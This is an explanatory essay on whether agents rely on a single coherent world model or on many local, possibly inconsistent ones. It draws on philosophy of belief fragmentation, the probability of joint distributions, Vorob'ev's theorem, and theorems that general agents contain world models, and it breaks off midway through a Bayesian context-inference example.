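# Do intelligent agents use one world model or many local ones? The evidence and what it means for AI design

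## One world model or many: what is being claimed

A world model is whatever in an agent lets it predict how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. A driver who slows down before an icy bend relies on one, and so does a chess program that works out the reply to a move before making it. Researchers disagree about how many such models an intelligent agent has. Some think it has a single model that it uses for everything. Others think it has many limited models, some of which may conflict, and that the situation determines which it uses. The dispute spans philosophy, psychology, neuroscience and AI, and much of it arises because people mean different things by "one model".

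In a small and much-discussed example, the philosopher David Lewis admitted in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982) that he had once held three inconsistent beliefs about Princeton, New Jersey. He thought that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Lewis allowed each belief a margin of 20 degrees, but a street within 20 degrees of east–west and a railroad within 20 degrees of north–south must still differ in direction by at least 50 degrees.

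Lewis raised the case in a dispute about logic. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, yet a person with contradictory beliefs does not believe everything. Lewis's explanation was that his own beliefs had broken into overlapping fragments. One contained the belief about the street, another the belief about the railroad, and both contained the belief that the two ran parallel. He used different fragments in different situations and never combined them in his reasoning. When he put the fragments together, he immediately came to think that both the street and the railroad ran roughly northeast–southwest.

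Andy Egan's *Fragmented Models of Belief* (2021) describes the behaviour that would lead an observer to attribute beliefs like these to someone. Asked for north on Nassau Street, this Lewis points at right angles to the street. Asked on the train, he points along the tracks. Anywhere in town he will say that the street and the tracks run parallel, and he gets from one to the other by walking at right angles to them. Egan thinks Lewis is acting on one consistent map in the street and a different consistent map on the train. A single, contradictory set of beliefs would get his behaviour wrong, Egan argues, because someone who believed in an impossible town might choose directions at random or give up, and Lewis does neither. Frank Ramsey had described belief as a map by which we steer, but Egan prefers Seth Yalcin's amendment, in which belief is an atlas from which we select the maps.

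### The terms

Each page of Lewis's atlas is a *local model*, which covers a limited set of variables or situations and which the agent can use without consulting the rest of what it knows. A *unified model* is a single model that produces all the agent's predictions. *Context* is the kind of situation the agent thinks it is in, and it determines which local model the agent uses. *Fragmentation* means that an agent stores or uses its beliefs in separate groups that need not agree.

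Context has to include the task as well as the place. Egan adapts the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's case of a shrewd chess player who cannot put his strategy into words. The player sits in the common room playing expertly and, during the same game, gives his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their games. The place and time are the same, but he uses good beliefs about chess when he moves pieces and bad ones when he talks.

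Probability theory lets us state exactly what is wrong with Lewis's beliefs taken together. A *joint distribution* assigns a probability to every combination of values of all the variables. A set of beliefs, or of local models, is *coherent* if a single joint distribution can reproduce all of it. The three claims about Princeton can be true or false in eight combinations, and the one in which all three are true must have probability zero because it is geometrically impossible. Suppose Lewis was 90 percent sure of each claim. The probability that at least one is false would then be at most 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 percent, so the probability that all three are true would be at least 70 percent. Since that probability must be zero, no joint distribution fits his beliefs. If he wants to be equally confident of all three claims and remain coherent, he can be at most two thirds sure of each. He reaches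 that limit by assigning a probability of one third to each of the three combinations in which exactly one claim is false.

Each of his fragments is coherent on its own, but together they are inconsistent, and someone who never consults two at once may not notice for years.

### The case for many models

One argument for many models starts from how much computation a single detailed model would take. In *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World*, a post about large language models (LLMs, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next), David Manheim imagines someone choosing a restaurant using physics. If everything is physics, this person could in principle simulate each possible dinner at the quantum level, run a few billion scenarios per restaurant and pick the restaurant with the best average outcome. In practice, people compare reviews. Similarly, a biologist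 who understands chemistry will still use rules of thumb about hormones to think about a hormone's effect on a patient, rather than work through the chemical reactions.

Choosing the right model is itself a skill. Manheim describes a physics test in which students are given an object's mass, volume, temperature, velocity and position, and must work out how much energy it will transfer to the ground on impact. A reasonably good student recognises a ballistics problem and ignores the temperature. A very good one might also consider heat transfer on landing. A weak one looks for any equation that contains some of the given quantities.

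People also switch models without saying so, often for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. For example, someone who asks a friend whether a plan is possible may get an answer about whether it is desirable. According to Manheim, language models similarly switch without any indication, depending on the kind of speaker the text so far suggests.

Manheim thinks people's world models are more unified than those of language models, and calls them "largely coherent". In his view, people usually know when they are guessing, and they can discuss fiction without taking it for fact because their model of the world includes the existence of fiction. He thinks language models separate fiction from fact less clearly, and gives the example of a question about the kinetic energy of a bludger, a flying ball in the Harry Potter books. A physicist objected in a comment that GPT-3.5, the model in Manheim's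 screenshots, had presented the ball as belonging to Harry Potter, and that a physicist might well have answered in much the same way. Manheim replied that language models do contain models of the world, but as "a bunch of fragments" instead of a single coherent one. His contrast is therefore one of degree, and the bludger example is weak evidence even for a difference of degree. In September 2025, Quanta Magazine similarly described generative AI as having scores of disconnected rules of thumb, some of which may contradict one another. How far this description holds depends on which systems people have tested and how.

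The restaurant argument rules out an agent that consults everything it knows, in full detail, at every decision. It gives no reason to think that the agent's models disagree, since restaurant reviews do not contradict quantum physics. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who argues for a single world model, shares the observation behind the restaurant argument. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he remarks that the two of them could in principle describe their conversation in quantum field theory, but that nobody ever does this.

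### One engine, or one model with disputed regions

LeCun defines a world model as one that predicts the next state of the world from a given state and an action the agent imagines taking. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) asks whether a brain could contain all the such models an animal needs to survive. He hypothesizes that animals and humans have "only one world model engine", somewhere in the prefrontal cortex (the front part of the brain, important in planning), and that they reconfigure it for each task.

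With a single engine, what an agent learns in one task is available in the others, and it can reason by analogy by applying the model configured for one situation to another. An agent with a separate model for every situation might learn on the road that ice is slippery and have to learn it again on the pavement. LeCun makes this argument about efficiency in what he describes as a position paper. It gives a reason to look for a single engine in the brain but does not show that the brain has one.

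The same paper describes common sense as "a collection of models of the world". The two statements are compatible if the models are settings of the engine, but the hypothesis is then weaker than it first sounds. The engine could make incompatible predictions about a wet road when configured for driving and for walking, and the hypothesis would still be true. Meta AI, LeCun's employer at the time, summarized the proposal in *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), which describes the world model as a simulator of the part of the world relevant to the task at hand. Someone who believed in local models could accept that description with few reservations.

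In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Thane Ruthenis argues more directly for joining models together. He imagines an AI that learns both to play chess and to argue with people. If the two activities never affect each other, two separate models are enough. But if a person argues with the AI during a match, their style of play reveals something about how they think, a heated argument distracts them from the board, and losing the game may change which arguments will persuade them. The AI could even start an argument to win the game, which would require a planner with access to both bodies of knowledge. Since it is often impossible to tell beforehand which facts will matter for which goal, Ruthenis concludes that the planner needs access to all of them. He concedes that language models at the time did not seem to bring their facts together in one place, and suspects that a unified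 model becomes useful only at a higher level of ability.

The argument holds only if the tasks interact and the interaction matters enough to be worth tracking. Lewis kept his two maps of Princeton for some time because he could get around well enough with them.

Ruthenis also redescribes apparent cases of many models as cases of one. A commenter on his post proposed that an AI capable of science would need several world models that disagree, and would have to weigh them by probability. Ruthenis mostly agreed, but he would say that the agent has one world model and is considering several candidates for the structure of some region of it. For example, a detective with two suspects has two stories about who was in the library, but practically everything else she believes, about the house and about how poison works, is the same in both.

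This fits the detective better than it fits Lewis. The detective knows her stories compete, and she will hedge if you ask her who did it. Lewis's maps never competed, because he never compared them. In Egan's version he points to north without hedging, but because the street and the railroad both run northeast–southwest, the two directions he gives are about 90 degrees apart. Hedging therefore helps distinguish the two kinds of agent. An agent with rival candidates for one region should show some doubt when asked about that region, while a fragmented agent need not.

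Ruthenis suggests that people keep their single world model in compressed form and work out the details on demand, so they don't see all of it at once. The model can also contain different ways of classifying the same things that don't translate into each other. For example, sorting humanity by ethnicity and sorting it by profession both produce useful concepts, but nobody could recover the concept of a mathematician from a classification by ethnicity.

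### Whether models can be ranked

If two models divide up the world differently, it may be unclear what would make one truer than the other. Richard Ngo, in *Frames in context*, illustrates this with an economist and an environmentalist debating climate change. He uses "frame" to mean a model that may supply values and recommendations along with its predictions. The economist is much better at predicting the specific consequences of many policies. The environmentalist makes a few large predictions, such as that certain measures will not keep atmospheric carbon dioxide below 450 parts per million, and considers most of the economist's figures irrelevant. Average accuracy can't determine whose model is truer, because anyone can raise their average by predicting only trivial things or things they are sure of. Ngo thinks a sensible listener should take both perspectives into account instead of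 trying to discard the less true one.

Ngo then makes a stronger claim, that we cannot assign probabilities to frames at all. Probabilities over a set of hypotheses add up to one because exactly one hypothesis is supposed to be true. But frames overlap, and the economist and the environmentalist may each be right about many things. Ngo differs here from Ruthenis, whose candidates for a single region exclude each other and so can be assigned probabilities.

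One reader of the post responded by asking how a frame differs from a hypothesis, and suspected there might be no difference. Another argued that nearly everything Ngo wanted already exists in predictive processing, a theory on which the brain is a hierarchy of models that constantly predict their inputs. Models in that theory overlap freely but are still judged by prediction error, so overlap alone does not rule out a common measure. Ngo agreed that the two ideas are close, but doubted that the theory does justice to explicit planning and reasoning. The objection also leaves open which predictions to count, which is what the economist and the environmentalist disagree about. Ngo's partial answer is to think of models as traders in a prediction market, who profit only by beating the current price and so earn nothing for predicting the obvious. A trader's wealth then indicates how true a model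 is compared with the others in the market. This gives a ranking of sorts, but it shifts when the competing models change.

### Three senses of "one model"

An agent has *one store* if all its predictions draw on the same memory or, in an artificial neural network, on the same parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It has *one picture* if its predictions are all consistent, so that a single joint distribution could reproduce them. It has *one model in use* if it uses its whole model for every decision.

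An agent can be unified in one of these senses and divided in another. A friend of Egan's was watching a film during a thunderstorm when the power failed, so the friend went upstairs to check email on the computer. The friend knew that the power was out and that computers need electricity, so the mistake was embarrassing but taught the friend nothing new. As far as anyone can tell, the friend had one store and used only part of it. Whether the friend also lacked one picture depends on how we interpret the trip upstairs. If the friend was predicting that the computer would start, that prediction conflicted with everything else the friend knew about electricity.

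Separate maps can also form a single picture. If a publisher draws every sheet of a road atlas from the same survey, the driver has many maps but one picture, and opens one sheet at a time. Lewis lacked a single picture, and he left open whether this was because of how he stored his beliefs or how he used them. His pointing does not settle the question, because one memory with poor access and two separate memories could both produce the same behaviour.

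Given these distinctions, several of the positions are compatible. Manheim's restaurant example is evidence against one model in use, LeCun's engine is mainly a claim about one store, and Lewis's story is about the lack of one picture, so all three could be right about the same person. Egan points out that the standard formal tools of philosophy have a built-in assumption that people use everything they know in every decision, though hardly anyone would say so outright. With these tools, philosophers represent a person's beliefs by a single set of possibilities, or a single assignment of probabilities, and use that one object to explain everything the person does on the basis of belief, so all the beliefs are "always on".

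### Tests that could tell them apart

A theory of many models can explain any behaviour if its defender may add a new model each time the behaviour changes. Egan takes this worry from the philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo, who point out that if contexts are divided finely enough, the theory just lists what the subject is disposed to do in needlessly elaborate language. Ngo similarly concedes that the more broadly frames are defined, the harder it is to see how they constrain anyone's expectations. The single-model view has the same weakness, since one engine with enough settings can also match any behaviour after the fact. So evidence is useful only if it could have turned out differently, and three kinds of observation meet that standard.

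*Transfer* occurs when something learned in one context has an effect in another. For example, someone could tell Lewis on the train that the tracks run northeast–southwest, then ask him to point north the next day on Nassau Street. If his answer there improves too, the two contexts share at least part of a store, as we would expect from LeCun's hypothesis. A failure to transfer is harder to interpret. The stores may be separate, or the agent may have a single store but not retrieve the lesson. The agent may also have correctly judged that the lesson does not apply, just as someone who slips on ice should not become wary of carpets.

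An experimenter can test whether an agent has a single world model by asking it the same question in two contexts and comparing the answers. If the answers conflict, and the agent has learned nothing relevant in between, it does not have a single model. Matching answers are weaker evidence, because separate local models would also agree if they were accurate.

The remaining test is to change a cue that is irrelevant to the right answer and see whether the answer changes. Whether Lewis is on a train has no bearing on which way Nassau Street runs. If his answer still changes back and forth with his location, then his location determines which model he uses, and he uses more than one. The change has to follow the cue reliably, because inattention also makes answers vary.

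It is also hard to find a cue that carries no information. Egan describes a woman, Lucille, who cannot say what the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* was called, but who answers "Yes, of course" when asked whether it was Gretl. He treats this as one piece of information that she can access for the second question but not the first. He may well be right, but the second question also supplies a name, and Lucille could be relying on that. To rule this out, someone would also have to ask her whether the youngest was called Brigitta and see whether she says no just as quickly.

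## Mathematical arguments about cost, consistency and competence

Part of the dispute is mathematical. Calculations and proofs can establish, without experiments, how much memory a single joint distribution would take, when separate local models can be combined into one consistent model, and how much an agent must know about its surroundings to act well in them.

### What a single model would cost

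A joint distribution over n yes/no variables assigns a probability to each of 2^n combinations. The probabilities must add up to one, so the agent can work out the last one from the others and needs to store 2^n − 1 numbers. That is 1,023 numbers for ten variables and more than a billion for 30. Well over 300 things could be true or false of an ordinary kitchen, and even 300 variables would require about 2 × 10^90 numbers, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

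*Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act in. It contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold the entire game in his mind, with Emmy, who lives in the real world. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she cannot store even one fully detailed hypothesis about it, let alone a probability for every hypothesis. A standard Bayesian agent starts with a large collection of possible worlds and rules out those that conflict with its observations. Emmy cannot do this in the usual way, because no collection she could hold contains the true world. The survey's open problems include how an agent could keep several models of the same world at different levels of detail and move smoothly between them.

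Defenders of a unified model can rightly reply to the counting argument that an agent doesn't have to store a joint distribution as one table. The post *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* suggests a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences. The agent then stores a small table for each variable, giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes. If each yes/no variable has at most three direct causes, each table needs at most eight numbers. Thirty variables then take at most 240 numbers instead of about a billion, and 300 variables take at most 2,400. Together, these tables still determine a probability for every combination of all the variables, so the agent has a complete joint distribution.

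The agent can save more by reusing pieces of a model, as a programmer reuses a function. The post gives the example of a program for factorials (the factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), which computes each factorial from the one before. The full causal diagram of this computation would be infinite, but the program is only a few lines long. Similarly, an agent could use one model of a tree for every tree in a forest. Reuse partly answers the worry about Emmy, but only if the world is repetitive enough for a short description to cover it.

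The agent also does not have to consult everything it knows. Someone who sees a bird fly past the office learns nothing about the price of gasoline, so most of their model can stay as it was. Someone choosing between two dishes for lunch does not have to estimate how well the rest of their life will go after each one. They only need to estimate the difference between the outcomes, and most of the world will be the same either way.

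A reader of the post commented that their own thinking felt much more disjointed and local than the post suggested. The reply was that the agent is "behaviorally one big model" as long as its stored results are coherent, but that the implementation is a collection of small submodels that seldom interact. This concedes a good deal to the many-models view, since the agent still has one coherent picture of the world but no longer uses a single model.

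Even that claim depends on the agent keeping its saved results up to date. Some results take so much computation that a sensible agent will save them for later. When it learns something new, it may fail to update a saved result that depended on the old information, and its beliefs then contradict each other. Another commenter compared this kind of saving to compiling a slow, flexible program into fast, inflexible ones for particular cases. An agent that has done this has local models in every practical sense, and they can become inconsistent over time.

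The reply also assumes that most things have few direct causes, and that the agent can carry out the updates with little computation. The post describes the updating method for large and complicated models as an open problem. The agent also needs computing time as well as storage. When the connections in a diagram form many overlapping loops, all known methods for computing exact probabilities from it can take exponential time.

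### Local models that agree but do not fit together

Loops can also make local models inconsistent with one another. Suppose an office manager wants to predict where three employees, Ana, Ben and Cleo, will work tomorrow. Each works at home half the time and in the office the other half. The manager has one local model for Ana and Ben, who share a desk, another for Ben and Cleo, who share a parking space, and a third for Ana and Cleo, who share a locker. Each model gives a probability of 0.9 that one of the two people will be at home and the other in the office.

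These local models agree wherever they overlap. For example, both models that include Ana give her a 50 percent chance of being in the office. If the manager compared any two of the three models, she would find no contradiction.

Still, no joint distribution can reproduce all three. With three people and only two places, at least two people must be in the same place, so at most two of the three pairs can be apart on any day. The average number of pairs apart is therefore at most 2. But that average must equal the sum of the three probabilities, which for the manager is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7.

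To see where the conflict enters, start with only the models for Ana and Ben and for Ben and Cleo. The manager can combine these by "gluing" them together at Ben, the person they have in common:

P(Ana, Ben, Cleo) = P(Ana, Ben) × P(Ben, Cleo) / P(Ben)

The result is a joint distribution that reproduces both models. In it, Ana and Cleo are in different places with probability 0.18, because they are apart only when exactly one of the other two pairs is apart (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). The manager's third model gives 0.9 for the same probability, but other ways of combining the first two models can raise it only to 0.2, because the three pairs' probabilities of being apart cannot add up to more than 2.

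The Soviet mathematician Nikolai Vorob'ev worked out when this can happen. His theorem concerns whether separate distributions over different groups of variables can all come from a single joint distribution. It arose in the study of coalition games, as *Memory cost of quantum contextuality with Pauli observables* (2025) recounts. According to the review *Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (2021), he stated it in 1959 and proved it in 1962. Physicists now use it because some quantum measurements cannot be made together, so experiments yield separate statistics for each group that can.

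Vorob'ev's condition depends only on which variables appear together in which local models. *On monogamy of non-locality and macroscopic averages* (2014) gives a simplified version that can be checked on paper by repeating two steps. The first step removes any variable that appears in only one local model. The second removes any model whose remaining variables all appear in a single other model. If repeating these steps removes everything, the arrangement is *acyclic*, and local models that agree on their overlaps will always fit into a joint distribution. Otherwise, the arrangement contains a cycle, and some sets of local models will agree on every overlap but not fit into a joint distribution.

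The procedure succeeds when the manager has only two models, one for Ana and Ben and one for Ben and Cleo. Ana appears in only one model, so the manager crosses her out, which leaves Ben alone in that model. Ben also appears in the model with Cleo, so the manager removes the smaller model and can then cross out the rest. With all three models, everyone appears twice and she cannot take the first step. *Possibilistic collapse and extremality of simplicial distributions* (2026) describes the general family that includes this triangle, where every group that leaves out just one variable has a model. A key step in Vorob'ev's proof was showing that agreement can fail in these arrangements.

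A cycle makes conflict possible but not inevitable. If each of the manager's models had given 0.6 instead of 0.9, the sum would have been 1.8, and a joint distribution would exist. For example, all three people could be in the same place with probability 0.1, and each could be the odd one out with probability 0.3.

The proof of the favourable half of the theorem shows why acyclic arrangements are safe. *Necessary and sufficient condition for contextuality from incompatibility* (2018) restates it in terms of graphs and builds the joint distribution one variable at a time. The variables can be ordered so that each new one connects to the existing distribution through a single group whose joint probabilities are already fixed. The new variable therefore never has to meet two separate constraints at once. In the triangle, Cleo cannot satisfy both the model she shares with Ben and the one she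 shares with Ana.

This theorem gives some support to the case for many local models. If the models form an acyclic arrangement and each agrees with its neighbours about what they share, together they amount to one coherent model, and the agent never has to check the whole. But most people's knowledge is unlikely to be acyclic. For example, work affects sleep, sleep affects mood, and mood affects work. With a separate model for each pair, an agent could check every overlap, find that they all agree, and still be incoherent.

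### What inconsistency costs

The usual argument that this matters is that the manager can be made to lose money. She considers 0.9 a fair price for a bet that pays 1 if Ana and Ben are in different places. Suppose someone sells her this bet and the same bet on each of the other two pairs, for 2.7 in total. At most two of the bets can pay out, so she gets back at most 2 and loses at least 0.7 whatever happens. If all three people stay at home, she loses the full 2.7. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. The seller needs to know only that the three prices add up to more than 2, and nothing about the employees.

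The argument works only if the seller can bet with her in all three contexts. If the manager only makes decisions about Ana and Ben's desk, nobody can force this loss on her, and her estimate for that pair may even be correct. Lewis's two maps of Princeton were harmless for the same reason.

She can also lose money without anyone trying to take it from her. The employees' actual habits do fit a joint distribution, so the true probabilities for the three pairs add up to at most 2. Her estimates add up to 2.7, so at least one of them is too high by 0.23 or more. Suppose she bets on Ana and Ben on Mondays, on Ben and Cleo on Tuesdays and on Ana and Cleo on Wednesdays, always at a price of 0.9. If the employees' habits are the same on all three days, she will lose an average of at least 0.7 a week. She might not lose in any given week, but over a year she almost certainly will. She loses because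 she regularly acts in all three contexts, and a clever opponent would only make the loss certain and immediate.

She could avoid a sure loss without changing her beliefs by refusing to pay more than two thirds for any of the bets, because the prices would then add up to at most 2. The argument therefore applies only to an agent that acts on its probabilities without a safety margin.

Repairing the inconsistency also takes work, because the manager first has to find it. With 300 variables there are 4,455,100 groups of three, and she could check them all and still miss conflicts that involve longer loops. She then can't use the sure-loss argument to decide what to change. She could lower all three estimates to two thirds, or leave two at 0.9 and lower the third to 0.2. She needs evidence about the employees to judge which is closer to the truth, and either change may affect other beliefs that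 depend on these estimates. *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* similarly suggests that an agent may need a lot of thinking to resolve an inconsistency among its saved results.

So an agent can reasonably tolerate some inconsistency when the expected losses are too small to justify the effort of finding and repairing it. This does not show that fragmentation is good for the agent, which still has a reason to reconcile its models when their contexts often occur together or the stakes are high.

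### Information that depends on the task

The philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo defend fragmentation on different grounds. They think an ordinary description of what someone believes leaves out an essential fact, which is when the person can use that information. In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) give the example of a bank manager who can open a safe by turning its dials but might well be unable to recite the combination with her hands in her pockets. To explain her success, we have to specify both the information she has and the conditions under which she can access it.

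A person can have information available for one purpose but not for another. For example, someone who can spell "dreamt" without hesitation may be unable to think of an English word that ends in "mt". *Fragmentation and Information Access* therefore represents a state of mind as an "access table", which assigns a batch of information to each purpose. In this model, a sudden insight is a change in the table that makes information from one purpose available for another.

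Access tables help with a problem in decision theory. The standard theory assumes that agents are *logically omniscient*, or certain of every logical and mathematical truth. Suppose a safe opens with the smallest prime number above 1,000, and a note on the table gives the answer. A logically omniscient agent knows the answer is 1,009 and has no reason to read the note, but anyone else should read it. Egan's *Comments on Elga and Rayo* (2021) mentions a similar case, in which a man called Watson should look at a note even though the standard theory gives him no reason to.

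*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) develops a decision theory that can explain this. The theory represents one state of mind by a set of probability assignments, each linked to a particular kind of choice. An agent facing a choice tries to get the best expected result according to the probabilities linked to that kind of choice. The theory also assumes local coherence. As the agent's attention shifts, further batches of "obvious" logical information become available to it. According to the paper's abstract, the agent can then also maximize expected utility when deciding what to attend to.

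The office manager fits this theory well. Her access table has one row each for the desk, the parking space and the locker, and each row is coherent. She has no good reason to think about the three arrangements together if little depends on them, but doing so is worth the effort if she is about to spend a large sum on all three. She may then notice that three people cannot all be in different places when there are only two places. She can use the theory to decide whether to look for an inconsistency before she knows that she has one.

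Aaron Norby argued in *Against Fragmentation* (2014) that appeals to fragmented belief are trivial because they could be made to account for almost anything. Elga and Rayo had the same worry about dividing contexts too finely, so the disagreement is mainly about whether they can constrain the theory enough to prevent this.

The assumption of local coherence rules out some tables. Someone who is thinking about where both Ana and Ben are, and is sure that each is at home, should also be sure that both are at home. A table that made the two facts available together but not the obvious conclusion would violate the assumption. How much this rules out depends on what counts as obvious, and if a defender can decide that after seeing the behaviour, the assumption rules out very little. It is more convincing to specify the conditions of access in advance, for instance by predicting that the bank manager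 will give the correct combination when she is allowed to mime turning the dials.

Fragmentation may not be the right explanation for failures to access information. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers a chess player who overlooks that a move leads to an easy checkmate. He doubts that the player believed in some impossible situation in which the move was safe, and finds it more promising to suppose that the player failed to combine information stored in different fragments. Yet he calls this "a crude simplification". *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from another account of limited access, which concerns how representations are processed. Arithmetic shows why one might want an alternative. A person multiplying 17 by 24 takes some time to reach 408, and it would be odd to say that another part of their mind had the answer all along. A failure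 to draw a conclusion is therefore poor evidence of separate stores, because an agent with a single, perfectly consistent store would also fail to draw most of the conclusions that follow from it.

### What competent behaviour reveals

The arguments so far concern beliefs that an agent could have without ever testing them, but an agent that acts successfully is more constrained. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that if an agent can achieve a sufficiently wide range of goals that take several steps, someone who knows only how the agent would act can work out an approximate model of its environment. This goes against the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour could arise without any internal representation of it.

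The theorem concerns a simplified environment with a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, and the *transition probability* P is the probability that this action in this state leads to a particular next state. The proof assumes that:

- the agent can always see which state it is in;
- the transition probabilities stay the same over time;
- the agent can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions;
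- there are at least two actions to choose from;
- the agent's policy is deterministic, so that it always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.

A goal consists of subgoals that the agent must achieve in order. It may offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The *depth* n of a goal is the largest number of subgoals in any alternative. The agent's *failure rate* δ measures how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.2, the agent's probability of achieving each goal must be at least 80 percent of the highest possible probability.

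Under these assumptions, the agent's policy determines an estimate of each transition probability, and the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by offering the agent a series of choices. For example, a robot might have probability P of picking up a cup on each attempt. To meet its goal, it must either take one action first and then succeed in at most k of 25 attempts, or take a different action first and then succeed in more than k of them. The robot cannot affect how often it succeeds, so it can only choose the more likely alternative, and its first action shows which one that is.

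The sensible choice is to aim for more than k successes when k is 0, and for at most k when k is 25, since more than 25 is impossible. As k rises, the robot switches from the first goal to the second near the median number of successes. If P is 0.5, a perfect robot will switch at 12 or 13. Dividing by 25 gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52, without anyone asking the robot for a probability or looking inside it.

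Each attempt takes two subgoals (getting into position for the action, and its outcome), and the opening action adds one more, so 25 attempts correspond to a depth of 51. With P = 0.5, δ = 0 and n = 51, the bound is √(0.5 / 50) = 0.1. The bound is looser for a worse agent. With a failure rate of 0.99, it rises to 1 at this depth, which gives no information. At a depth of 5,001, however, the bound for the same agent is 0.1 again. So an agent with even a small relative chance of success at very long tasks must have an accurate model.

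The bound is looser for rare events, relative to their probability. If the robot drops the cup once in a hundred attempts, the bound for a perfect agent at depth 51 is about 0.02, twice the probability itself. Such an agent could treat dropping the cup as impossible and still stay within the bound.

Richens and colleagues also proved that the result fails for agents that pursue only immediate goals. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to produce the desired next state, but not how likely. If all the robot's ways of gripping the cup work equally well, any choice of grip is optimal, whether they always succeed or always fail, so the robot's choices give no information about P. Much successful behaviour might therefore require no world model in this sense, as long as only the immediate consequences of each decision matter.

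The same group tested a simplified version of the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of training. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. The method worked well on average even though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption about the failure rate.

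The experiment shows that someone can recover an agent's world model without access to its internals, even when the agent is less reliable than the theorem requires. It does not show that an agent without a world model will develop one, because the researchers built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. It allows the agent to choose its actions at random, provided its failure rate is below one half. This method of proof requires that limit because an agent with a failure rate of one half could toss a coin between the two alternatives every time and reveal nothing. Randomness also makes the estimate less precise. For the cup with P = 0.5 and a depth of 51, the bound rises from 0.1 to about 0.18, even with a failure rate of zero.

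His theorem also covers agents that cannot fully see which state they are in, even if all the states look the same. Cifuentes explains that the goals are still about the true, hidden states, so the agent may achieve a goal without noticing. Only its first action requires knowledge, because after that it can move at random until it reaches the right state, with no penalty for taking a long time. If the goals were about what the agent observes, it might not need to know the transition probabilities at all, and Cifuentes suspects that a penalty for slowness could also make the result false. The extension is therefore weaker than it sounds as an account of people or robots, which have to judge their success by what they can see.

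Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough. For an agent with a deterministic policy, each goal needs only two alternatives, such as a run of successes or a run of failures. If a robot treats seven successes in a row as about as likely as a single failure, its probability of success must be near 0.8, because 0.8^7 is about 0.21. With such goals, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the bound in the original theorem.

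### How far competence limits disagreement

These theorems are about what someone can recover from an agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues say the theorems prove that the agent's policy contains a world model, but not how the agent uses it. The theorems leave open whether the agent has one store, because a committee of specialists, each with its own memory, would also satisfy the assumptions if it performed as well as a single engine. They also leave open whether the agent has one model in use, since it could consult a different local model for every goal.

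The theorem's error bounds also bear on whether an agent has one world model, although this is an inference from the theorem and not part of it. Two estimates that are each within some error of the truth can differ by at most twice that error. Suppose that a robot uses one local model in the kitchen and another in the workshop, and that both cover picking up the same cup, which behaves the same way in both rooms. If the robot is perfect at goals of depth 51 in both contexts and the true probability of some outcome is 0.5, both models' estimates must lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so they differ by at most 0.2. At a depth of 5,001, they differ by at most 0.02. The more competent the agent is in both contexts, the less its local models can differ, whether or not they share anything.

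The same reasoning applies to the office manager. Competence can make an agent's estimates nearly consistent without making them exactly consistent. If each of her three estimates were within 0.2 of the truth, they could add up to at most 2.6, so they could not all be 0.9. They could still be slightly inconsistent. For example, they could all be 0.7, which adds up to 2.1.

The argument applies only where the agent is competent in both contexts at tasks that depend on the same fact. Two local models can differ on something that affects only immediate choices in one of them. They can also differ on rare events. If the true probability of dropping the cup is 0.01, one model could assign it 0 and the other 0.03, and both would be within the bound.

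Real agents are also better at some things than others. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) starts from this observation and replaces the single guarantee for the whole environment with guarantees for individual transitions, each based on goals chosen to test that transition. An agent might turn out to have an accurate model of picking up cups but no reliable model of carrying them upstairs. This fits the many-models view better than the original theorem does, because it allows for an agent whose knowledge is accurate only in some areas, although the limit on disagreement still holds within each of those areas.

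Richens and colleagues mention a variant of their theorem that assumes the agent acts nearly as well as possible according to its own model, even if that model is wrong. This replaces the assumption that the agent succeeds in the real environment, and the same method then recovers the agent's own model. Someone could test whether an agent uses a single model by applying the method in two contexts and comparing the results. If the estimates of the same transition differed by more than their combined errors, no single model could account for the agent's behaviour in both contexts.

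## How Bayesian inference chooses among models by context

An agent with several local models has to work out which one applies, often without any direct signal. Tabas, Fiser and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structuring the World* that people and animals rarely know for certain whether the context has changed or, if it has, whether they have met the new one before. Working this out from observations is called *context inference*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities from evidence, gives an exact way to do it, and many theories of learning assume that brains do something similar.

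### Weighing two contexts

Suppose a hotel porter is fetching suitcases from a storeroom. Empty ones weigh 2 kg and packed ones weigh 10 kg. He has a local model for each kind and must decide how hard to pull before he knows which kind he is lifting.

He starts with a *prior* probability for each context. If 80 percent of the suitcases in the storeroom are empty, the priors are 0.8 for empty and 0.2 for packed. He then notices that this suitcase has an airline tag. Each local model gives a probability for that observation, called a *likelihood*. Only 10 percent of the empty suitcases have a tag, but 60 percent of the packed ones do, so the likelihoods are 0.1 and 0.6. Bayes' rule combines the two:

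P(context | observation) = P(context) × P(observation | context) / P(observation)

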